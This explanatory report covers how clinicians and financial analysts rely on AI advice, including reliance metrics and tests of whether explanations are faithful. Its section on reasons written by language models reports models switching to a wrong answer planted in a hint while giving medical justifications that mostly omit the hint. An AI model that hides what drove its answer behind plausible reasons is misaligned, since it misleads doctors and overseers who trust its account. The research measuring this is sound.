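# Interface Design, Training and Accountability for Clinicians and Financial Analysts Who Use AI

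## How professionals use AI advice and how reliance is measured

Doctors, nurses, loan officers and financial analysts increasingly make decisions with a computer's suggestion already on the screen. Such software, called decision support, gives a professional a prediction, recommendation or summary and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals and banks keep a person in this role partly because they are often legally expected to and partly as a safeguard, assuming that a trained person will notice when the software is wrong. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing an AI's output, and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Whether the safeguard works depends on two skills that are in tension, accepting good advice and catching bad advice, and both can be measured.

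### Three kinds of tool

A risk score estimates how likely a future event is. In a hospital, it might use vital signs and laboratory results to estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a bank, it might estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default. The user usually cannot check the score when they receive it, because the outcome is not yet known.

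AI tools that read images or documents look for something already in them. One product marks possible lung cancer on a chest radiograph, and another extracts debt and revenue figures from a company's accounts. It helps that the user can look at the same image or page, but the flags can still mislead. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a guide to performance metrics for radiologists, works through the example of a detector for blood clots in the lung that turn up on scans ordered for other reasons. The detector finds 94% of the clots and correctly clears 95% of the scans without one. In a hospital where 3% of scans contain such a clot, it is about 95% accurate, yet 63% of its flags are false alarms. On the same figures, about 99.8% of the scans it does not flag have no such clot.

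The third kind is the assistant built on a large language model, a system that generates text. A clinician might use one to draft a reply to a patient's message, and an analyst might use one to draft a note on a company. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. The first analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, accepts it without checking the figures and finishes in six minutes. A comparison of time alone would favour the second analyst, whose brief still contains both errors. Errors in generated text are also hard to count, because users rarely accept or reject a whole page and more often edit parts of it.

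Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish decision support from decision substitution, in which the clinician adopts the recommendation with little or no assessment. They argue that substitution happens whenever a recommendation rests on more factors than anyone could weigh in the clinical time available, whatever the vendor calls the product.

### How the two professions differ

People learn to judge advice by seeing how it turned out, which can take a long time in both fields. An emergency doctor may know within hours whether a patient had sepsis, but a radiologist who clears a mammogram may not know for years whether that was correct. To make sure its normal mammograms were truly normal, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) used images from women with two to three years of stable follow-up. Delays vary more in finance. A trader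 sees a price move within minutes and a fraud analyst may hear from a cardholder within days, but a lender waits months or years for a default. The lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so nearly all of its wrongful refusals go undetected.

Licensing also differs between medicine and finance. Doctors and nurses hold personal licences, which a professional board can suspend. In finance, licensing depends on the role. American stockbrokers register as individuals, but a credit analyst inside a bank generally holds no licence, and the banking supervisor deals with the bank. A doctor who passes on a wrong AI figure may therefore have to answer to a professional board, while an analyst may have to answer to a manager.

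Catching an error late is generally more useful in finance than in acute medicine, because more of the damage can be undone. A lender can reconsider a refused loan and a bank can unblock a card, usually at modest cost, but a doctor cannot recover the hours lost to untreated sepsis. There are exceptions in both fields, since money sent to a fraudster is often gone and a doctor can correct a draft message before sending it.

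### Reliance and trust

Reliance refers to whether a user accepts, changes or rejects AI advice. An override is a decision that departs from the advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, underreliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, takes two forms. People may follow bad advice, as when a doctor treats a clot that the software marked by mistake, or they may fail to act without a prompt, as when a doctor overlooks a real clot because the software marked nothing. AHRQ separately lists automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, especially a very reliable one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system are expected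 to stay aware that they may over-rely on it.

Trust is an attitude, and people's behaviour does not always match it. A nurse may distrust a sepsis alert but follow it anyway because the ward is busy. An analyst may trust a tool and still redo its numbers before a board meeting. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

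Researchers nevertheless often measure the attitude. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 clinical studies and found 57 that measured trust. Of those, 41 used questionnaires or other self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 compared trust with how well the AI performed. (Some used more than one method.)

Self-reports can mislead badly. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 crossover study in which automation bias accounted for nearly half of the errors that clinicians made with AI help, yet in interviews the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. Lay people's self-reports can mislead too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 participants visual puzzles, then an AI's answer, then an explanation of it. The explanation raised their confidence from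 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

Some further terms recur in research and in regulation.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Anything that purports to account for an AI output, such as feature weights, a highlighted image region, a written rationale or cited sources |
| Faithful explanation | An explanation that reflects how the model reached its output, whether or not it sounds plausible |
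| Calibrated confidence | Stated confidence that matches how often the model is right: of the answers it gives at 80%, about 80% are correct |
| Vignette | A written case that stands in for a real patient or client in an experiment |
| AI literacy | The knowledge and skill a person needs to use an AI system with an understanding of its limits |
| Intended use | The purpose, users and population for which developers designed and tested a tool |
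| Dataset shift | A difference between the data behind a model and the data it now meets |
| Effective challenge | In bank supervision, critical review of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed |
| Accountability | Being identifiable as responsible for a decision, having to justify it, and bearing consequences if it was wrong |

### The arithmetic of a second pair of eyes

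Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. When it is right, the user accepts the advice with probability *r*. When it is wrong, the user replaces it with the correct answer with probability *s*. A final decision can be right in only those two ways, so:

joint accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

If a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a professional who accepts 95% of its right advice and corrects 40% of its wrong advice will keep 855 right answers, wrongly reject 45, and fix 40 of the tool's 100 errors. The result is 895 correct decisions, a joint accuracy of 0.895, compared with 900 correct decisions for the tool alone.

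The person adds value over the AI only if joint accuracy exceeds *a*. Subtracting *a* × *r* from both sides gives the condition:

(1 − *a*) × *s* > *a* × (1 − *r*)

The person must correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. Here they correct a wrong answer in 4% of cases and spoil a right one in 4.5%, so they fall just short. Correcting 46% of the errors instead of 40%, or accepting 96% of the right advice instead of 95%, would have been enough.

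Dividing through gives *s* / (1 − *r*) > *a* / (1 − *a*). The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right, 9 to 1 in this case. The left-hand side is how many times likelier the person is to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. This professional's ratio is 8 to 1, which is too low. The required ratio rises quickly as tools become more accurate. Someone who spoils 5% of right answers cannot beat a tool that is more than about 95.2% accurate, even by fixing every error.

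If the professional behaves the same way but the tool is right only 70% of the time, joint accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785. This is well above the tool's own accuracy of 0.70, so supervision appears to help. But if the professional would get 80% right unaided, using the tool lowers their accuracy.

If the person's unaided accuracy is 80% on every sort of case, then out of 100 cases the person alone would correctly answer 56 of the 70 that the AI gets right and 24 of the 30 that it gets wrong. With the AI's advice, those figures become 66.5 and 12. The person gains 10.5 correct answers in the first group but loses 12 in the second, for a net loss of 1.5.

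Researchers use the word complementarity for a human-AI pair that outperforms its members working alone, but they differ on whether it must outperform both. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the pair outperform the AI. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, require that it outperform both the human and the AI. Across 106 experiments they cite, human-AI pairs did not meet this stricter standard on average.

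Two recent experiments, both with lay participants, report enough data to apply the formula. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

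| Case | *a* | *r* | *s* | Pair | *s* / (1 − *r*) | Needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, strong tool | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.895 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Worked example, weak tool | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.785 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Mishra and colleagues, verdict only | 0.75 | 0.678 | 0.438 | 0.618 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Mishra and colleagues, fullest display | 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.354 | 0.669 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
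| Cohen and colleagues, answer only | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.485 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Cohen and colleagues, AI-written explanation | 0.60 | 0.892 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

With the fuller display, the car buyers' accuracy rose by five points because they agreed with the AI more often. They accepted more of its correct advice but corrected only 35.4% of its errors, rather than 43.8%. Since the AI was right three times out of four, even indiscriminate agreement would raise accuracy, so accuracy alone hides the drop in corrected errors. The LSAT participants who saw explanations accepted more correct advice, corrected more errors and were more accurate than the AI. That result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because each condition had only 20 people.

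Schoeffer and colleagues show that two people can reach the same accuracy by relying on an AI in very different ways. With a 70%-accurate AI, one person can reach 60% accuracy by accepting only 30% of the recommendations, all of them right, and overriding every wrong one. Another can reach 60% by accepting 90% of the recommendations and catching no errors. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two, though the second person provides no safeguard against the AI's mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and so accepts both at the same rate, will not on average be more accurate than the AI.

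The formula counts every mistake equally, which no hospital does. If the 40 fixed errors in the first example were missed cancers and the 45 spoiled answers were unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want the professional to stay involved. A tool's *a* can also change at a hospital or bank other than the one where the developers tested it, and it can differ between outputs of the same tool, as it does between cases the clot detector flags and cases it doesn't. *r* and *s* change with *a*, because people adjust to the tool they are using. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones.

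### Measuring what advice changed

To estimate *r* and *s*, a researcher needs the right answer to every case and a record of what the user decided, but these are not enough to determine whether the advice changed the decision. For example, if software suggests pneumonia to a doctor who would have diagnosed it anyway, the doctor has not relied on the software.

Many experiments use a sequential design, in which participants give an answer, see the AI's advice, and can then change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the four outcomes that are informative about reliance. If the person is initially right and the AI is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching to the AI's answer is overreliance. If the person is initially wrong and the AI is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the answer is incorrect self-reliance. If the person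 and the AI agree from the start, researchers cannot infer reliance.

Acceptance rates can overstate how often professionals benefit from AI advice, because they include cases where the professional was already right. Suppose a professional who is right 80% of the time alone uses the 90%-accurate tool from the earlier example, and the two make mistakes independently. In 100 cases, both are right in 72 and only the AI is right in 18. Accepting 95% of the AI's right advice means accepting it in 85.5 cases, but only 13.5 of those are changes of mind. The professional therefore took useful advice in 75% of the cases where it could help. The professional also started out right in 8 of the AI's 10 errors, so correcting only 4 of the 10 could mean abandoning a right answer half the time.

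*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to do it. Sixteen reported accuracy. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched answers, but neither measure depends on whether the advice was correct. Thirteen measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance, which measures how often people switch to correct advice after starting with a wrong answer, and nine used relative self-reliance, which measures how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

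Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in sequential designs people may anchor on their first guess, and that in much real work nobody records a first guess because the case and the advice arrive together. For experiments with this concurrent design, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. This method can estimate averages but not what any one person would have done without the advice.

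A deeper objection concerns the definition itself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out right confuses whether the person has an accurate idea of how likely the AI is to be correct with whether they make the best choice given that idea. If a credit analyst has no information beyond a score that is right 95% of the time, accepting it every time is the best policy, yet one acceptance in twenty will still count as overreliance. The objection seems right, and it means that an overreliance rate is weak evidence of anyone's judgement unless the person had some way to spot the error.

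### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

As tools improve, the errors left for people to catch become rarer, which makes them harder to catch. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem for operators of chemical plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch for trouble. But vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log did not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

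The second difficulty Bainbridge saw is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. An analyst checking a model's forecast is in much the same position. The operator's own skill also fades from disuse. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely need to step in, may require the most spending on training.

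*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that vigilance experiments used brief signals that people could miss if their attention lapsed, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Laboratory work suggests that people still miss rare targets when the image stays in view. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

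Evans and colleagues tested how the rarity of cancer affects radiologists' detection of it. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. The settings also differed in other ways, and the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Still, all six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those 7 were visible enough to detect. The likely explanation is that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop looking sooner.

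Those radiologists were looking for tumours, so applying the result to AI mistakes is an inference. It is not a large one, because if a tool errs in 1% of cases, anyone checking its work is looking for something that appears 1% of the time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides some direct evidence from people overseeing an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are tiny, but if the pattern holds, one good result is enough to make people less wary.

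Inattention is one reason people check less, but checking less can also be a sensible use of time. In Lijo's model, suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a defect that is there and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed defect takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. An extra minute of checking saves time overall only while the error rate exceeds 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Below that rate, the best policy is not to check. Above it, a reviewer who checks the optimal amount lets through about 0.85% of drafts with an error *however good the model is*, so a better model speeds up the work without reducing the errors that remain. If the reviewer personally loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, the error rate below which checking isn't worth their time rises to 10%, which is one reason it matters who answers for the mistake.

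Lijo's model is a simplification, and Lijo tested it on AI reviewers rather than people. When Lijo understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. It also takes a lot of auditing to show that a tool is safe to leave unchecked. Someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below 0.85%.

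### What each kind of evidence can show

Technical tests can show whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but not whether it improves anyone's decisions, because they involve no users. Controlled experiments are the main source for *r* and *s*, because the researcher knows the right answers and can vary one thing at a time. However, they are short and artificial, and often include far more disease or far more AI errors than a normal week. Given Evans and colleagues' findings, people probably catch fewer errors at work than in the experiment.

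Records of daily use capture real behaviour at real error rates. But often nobody knows the right answer, so an override rate alone could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. Studies of tools in new settings show how *a* changes, but mostly leave out the user. Simulated juries can show whom ordinary people would blame in an invented case, though a court might decide differently. Written rules show what a regulator requires, but not whether compliance helps anyone.

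Research on AI advice covers some questions and groups much more than others. Of the 140 clinical studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 concerned diagnosis, and 86 of the 140 compared people with and without AI. Only 4 of the 26 studies of treatment decisions looked at what happened to patients. About 86% of all the studies reported a favourable result, but the reviewers do not treat this figure as an estimate of benefit, because "favourable" could mean higher accuracy, a faster workflow or a happier user. Outside medicine, most participants are not professionals. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers.

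Many published trials also used older models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which is much weaker than today's models. Even the 2026 experiments by Mishra and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues ran partly on GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and stronger models have since appeared. A better model raises *a*, so a trial in which doctors outperformed the AI may not apply to any tool a hospital could buy now. It probably also changes *s*, since its mistakes are rarer and may be harder to spot. Older trials can still show whether a warning or training course increases or reduces reliance, but finding the size of the effect requires measuring it again on the new tool's mistakes.

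## Tests of the explanation tools themselves

Developers attach explanations to AI output hoping that users will correct more of its errors without overriding more of its right answers. If a doctor can see that a pneumonia alert rests on a shadow at the base of the left lung, they can look at the shadow and judge for themselves. This depends on the explanation accurately describing what the model did, and engineers can test that before any doctor or loan officer sees the explanation.

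### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) estimates how many points each input added to or subtracted from a model's score. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players, with the inputs as the players.

Suppose a bank's model gives these risks of default:

| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10% | 22% |
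| High debt | 16% | 34% |

An applicant with high debt and missed payments scores 34%, which is 24 points above the 10% baseline. Debt's share of that increase depends on the order in which the two factors enter the calculation. If debt comes first, it raises the score from 10% to 16%, or 6 points. If it comes after missed payments, it raises the score from 22% to 34%, or 12 points. SHAP takes the average, 9 points. Missed payments add 12 points if they come first and 18 if they come second, for an average of 15. The two averages add up to the full 24 points.

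Separately, the two problems would add only 6 + 12 = 18 points. The other 6 arise from the combination, and SHAP splits them equally. With more inputs the rule is the same:

contribution of an input = average, over all possible orders, of (score just after adding it − score just before)

A model's 17 inputs can be ordered in about 356 trillion ways, so the software samples a few orders. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used four orders per case, which still took around 440 runs of the model. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants. Using a different group of applicants would change the calculated contributions.

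The 9 points for debt describe the model, not what causes people to default. If this applicant cleared the debt, the score would fall by 12 points (from 34% to 22%), not 9. The applicant's real risk could still stay much the same if high debt is simply common among people with unstable incomes.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, show how SHAP contributions can mislead a lender. They trained a model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and found that an applicant's previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs by SHAP contribution. The default still mattered, but it had already affected the applicant's loan grade, and its effect reached the model through that grade. A refusal letter based on the SHAP contributions would not mention the default.

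### Surrogates, heatmaps and comparison cases

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to the results. To make the copies, the software can delete words from a medical note or mask patches of a scan. Copies closer to the original count for more. The surrogate's weights become the explanation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the surrogate may not truthfully explain the original model, since it is only an approximation.

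LIME and SHAP can disagree even when both are working properly, as the loan example shows. SHAP divides the whole rise in risk from the baseline between the two problems, while LIME describes how the model behaves near this applicant. Suppose LIME gives weight only to the applicant and to the two versions of the applicant with one problem each. The linear model that fits those three scores gives debt 12 points and missed payments 18. These sum to 30 points, more than the actual rise of 24, so the linear model would predict a 4% risk for someone with neither problem, where the real model predicts 10%.

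For scans, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image to mark the regions that mattered most. One common method, Grad-CAM, works backwards from the predicted label to a late layer of the network and estimates how strongly each region there affected the prediction. The heatmap is coarse because that layer has a much lower resolution than the original image.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. If the bank refuses anyone above 25%, the applicant would have passed with low debt (22%) or with no missed payments (16%). Counterfactuals are unusually easy to verify because software can rerun the model with the change. But there are often many of them, and someone has to choose which to show. Only the first helps this applicant, who can pay off a debt but can't undo a missed payment. For a mammogram, the software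 has to generate a picture of a smaller or smoother lesion, and the picture may not be realistic.

Some tools instead show similar past cases. A retrieval system finds these cases after the model has made its prediction, so their similarity to the patient's case may not have affected the prediction. A prototype model calculates its prediction from the new image's similarity to learned examples. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, advises checking whether retrieved cases represent the relevant patient population.

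### Whether heatmaps follow the model

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it matches what an expert would expect, without being faithful to the model, and the reverse is also possible. Expert approval is therefore a poor test of faithfulness. For example, some models that detect a collapsed lung on chest radiographs have learned to rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the drain, which would rightly alarm a radiologist. An unfaithful one might highlight the edge of the lung, and the radiologist could not tell it from a faithful one by looking at it.

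In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran a more direct test, progressively replacing the learned parameters of trained image models with random ones. A faithful map should change a great deal as a model loses what it learned. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, several widely used methods kept producing similar heatmaps, apparently because they were mostly picking out edges and textures in the image. A method that fails this test cannot be explaining the model, but passing shows only that its maps depend on the model, not that they describe it accurately.

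Deletion tests are more demanding. The software removes the map's highlighted regions step by step and records whether the model's confidence falls as it should. Another measure, the pointing game, counts how often the hottest point on the map lands inside a lesion that experts have outlined. On mammograms, Grad-CAM scored 41% and two related methods scored 30% and 35%. These scores are low, but they do not settle whether the maps were unfaithful, because the model may have been relying on areas outside the lesion.

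Researchers rarely test explanation tools. Of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between 2016 and early 2021, 179 included explanations and only one formally measured their quality.

### Disagreement between methods

Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on their loan model. Eight inputs appeared in both top-ten lists, but only one appeared in both top threes. LIME's most important input, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The rank correlation across the eight shared inputs was 0.43, which could be due to chance with so few inputs. The rankings were averaged over 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so the different samples may explain some of the disagreement.

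They also found that the same input can raise one applicant's score and lower another's. Income raised the score for nearly half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. Some of this variation is legitimate, because the same income may be ample for a small loan and inadequate for a large one. But it means a loan officer cannot learn a general rule such as "higher income helps" from a few explanations.

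*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against believing whichever explanation matches their own view of the case when two methods conflict. The explanation is meant to check the model, and choosing the one they agree with defeats that purpose. Averaging the two sets of scores is not much better. Pratama and Tseng tried it and concluded that the result did not represent a consensus.

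One way to avoid the problem is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as logistic regression, where each input has a fixed weight. But simpler models can be less accurate. In Pratama and Tseng's test on 6,517 applications, their complex model missed 364 defaults and wrongly flagged 40 good applicants, while logistic regression missed 473 and wrongly flagged 570. Few lenders would accept that many more errors for a clearer explanation. A random forest, which is also hard to read, did almost as well as their model, so the gap is not specific to one complex design. Logistic regression is among the simplest options, though, and more flexible models that are still readable might close some of the gap.

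### Reasons written by language models

The reasons a language model gives for its own answer are usually fluent and plausible. Researchers test whether they are also faithful by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer changes as the reasons would imply.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each answer, the model had to list up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

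That figure is easy to over-read, because a step can support an answer without being necessary for it. If a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical ECG and raised cardiac enzymes, a good doctor would suspect a heart attack even with any one of the three missing, and could still honestly cite all three. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter. They put more weight on their finding that deletions fixed wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But there were few wrong answers to fix (8 in 100 for ChatGPT-5), and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

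Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six smaller or mostly open models, with 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The share was lower for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), which they interpret as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Another explanation is that easy questions tend to contain several sufficient clues, so the answer survives the loss of one, while a model that is close to choosing another answer will switch after a small change. Because the test counts every switch as proof that the concept mattered, it gives uncertain answers higher scores for faithfulness.

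Planting a false clue gives much stronger evidence, because the researcher knows what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Accuracy with no hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Reasons mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 69 points | 51% of cases |
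| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The models had answered most of these questions correctly without the hint. When given the hint, they usually gave the wrong answer and medical reasons for it, and two of the three hardly ever mentioned the hint. The software that searched the text for acknowledgements of the hint may have missed subtle ones, but it is unlikely to have missed hundreds. The hint was blunter than anything in a normal patient record. The nearest equivalent is probably a referral letter with a confident but mistaken diagnosis. If a model adopts that diagnosis and writes its own justification, a doctor could mistake this for an independent second opinion.

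Some weaknesses in older models do not persist. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as a pattern in where the correct option appeared, could steer answers without appearing in the stated reasons. Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar pattern and found almost no effect. Newer models have since replaced all three models they tested, so the effect of such hints needs to be measured again. Better performance on medical questions would not show that a model's stated reasoning produced its answers. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, an answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning did not produce it.

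The evidence from finance is thinner. AlMarri and colleagues had four small open models predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of Hong Kong securities licences. They also asked each model whether each input would raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, then compared the replies with the model's own SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the prompt, and guessing would give 33%. The researchers suspect that the models were responding to words such as "cash" and "profit" in the names of the inputs. The models also predicted poorly, some barely better than chance, so the result is weak evidence about tools that a bank would buy.

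Lenders may be more interested in using a language model to put SHAP values into plain English, because US law requires them to give reasons for some credit decisions. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) concludes that language models are better suited to this than to working out the reasons themselves. Even so, their explanations can be badly wrong. Pratama and Tseng examined one case in which an applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring model estimated the risk of default at 94%. The size of the loan contributed by far the most to that estimate, but the written explanation omitted it and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimate.

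This is a single case from a very small language model, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But it does show that careful instructions are not enough, since the prompt contained the right figures and told the model to use them. Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks that the finished text names only factors from the supplied list, gets their direction right and includes the largest one. If the text fails, the software can use a fixed template instead. The checks take little computation, and any one of them would have caught this explanation.

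Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons at all. They note that the "reasoning" on the screen is often a summary written by a smaller model, so it is even further from the original calculation. Their proposal seems too strong. If a model's reasons include a potassium level of 6.1, a nurse can check it against the chart, and a wrong figure is worth catching whether or not it affected the answer. The danger is that users will read the text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. It is safer to treat it as a list of claims to verify.

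### Cited sources

Citations are useful for the same reason. A doctor who follows a link and finds the recommended dose has good grounds for using it, even if the model produced the dose from memory and found the link afterwards. The main test of a citation is therefore whether the source supports the statement.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied this test to the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. These summaries are meant for the public rather than clinicians. The researchers split the answers into 24,060 statements but could score only about half of them (12,175) against a cited source. One answer said to keep a child awake, an instruction that appeared in none of the cited pages.

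Checking on this scale requires another AI model, which makes its own mistakes. The checking model agreed with human reviewers on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support that the model had missed, so automated counts like this will probably make citations look worse than they are.

*Med-V1* (2026) compared GPT-4o with the later GPT-5. GPT-5 produced far more claims and citations, but both models produced fewer supported claims than human experts. More references can make an answer look better grounded than it is, and they give the reader more to check.

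The same project ran its checker on about 57,000 statements in clinical guidelines, each citing a single article. Reviewers confirmed 32 cases in which the article contradicted the statement, so human authors evidently make such mistakes too. The count is a minimum because it includes only contradictions that the checker flagged and leaves out articles that were merely irrelevant. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a financial tool, although company filings would suit one because their figures can be checked directly.

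### Checking whether confidence is calibrated

A confidence score may be more useful than an explanation if it directs attention to the cases most likely to be wrong. Researchers check the scores by sorting predictions into bands and comparing the predicted probability in each band with the observed rate. Suppose a model gives 600 applicants a 10% risk of default and 400 a 30% risk. If 90 of the first group default, the observed rate is 15% and the model is off by 5 percentage points. If 120 of the second group default, the observed rate is 30%, which matches the prediction. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 percentage points. This average is called the expected calibration error, and a chart of the predicted and observed rates in each band is called a reliability diagram.

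Pratama and Tseng's loan model did badly on this check, with a calibration error of 11.7 points against the limit of 5 they had set. It was consistently off in the low-risk range, where most applicants fall. But it ranked applicants very well. Given one who defaulted and one who did not, it scored the defaulter higher about 95% of the time. A lender that only wants to review the riskiest tenth of applications could use such a model as it stands, but one that sets interest rates from the percentages would misprice its loans. Pratama and Tseng had not applied the usual remedy, which is to rescale the scores using data held back from training.

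Good calibration is not enough either. About 21.8% of the applicants in that dataset defaulted, so a model that gave everyone a 21.8% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which applicants were more likely to default. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out, such as when a tool is overconfident about older patients and underconfident about younger ones.

Image models often produce a probability for a label, but a high probability does not always mean the prediction is reliable. Two ways to estimate reliability are to run the same scan many times with different parts of the network switched off at random, and to compare several separately trained models. If the results vary widely, the scan may be unlike those in the training data, and the software can send it to a person. These estimates also need checking, because they can be wrong for an unfamiliar kind of patient.

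With a language model, a simple alternative is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answer stays the same. Bolla and colleagues caution against relying on this because consistent answers did worse on their test of faithfulness. But their figures suggest that consistency rises with accuracy, which is what a user most needs to know. Of the six models, the most accurate (87% of questions right) was also the most consistent (96%), and the least accurate (55%) was the least consistent (73%). These figures compare models, and a model can still give the same wrong answer to a particular question every time.

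### Reading a model's internal activity

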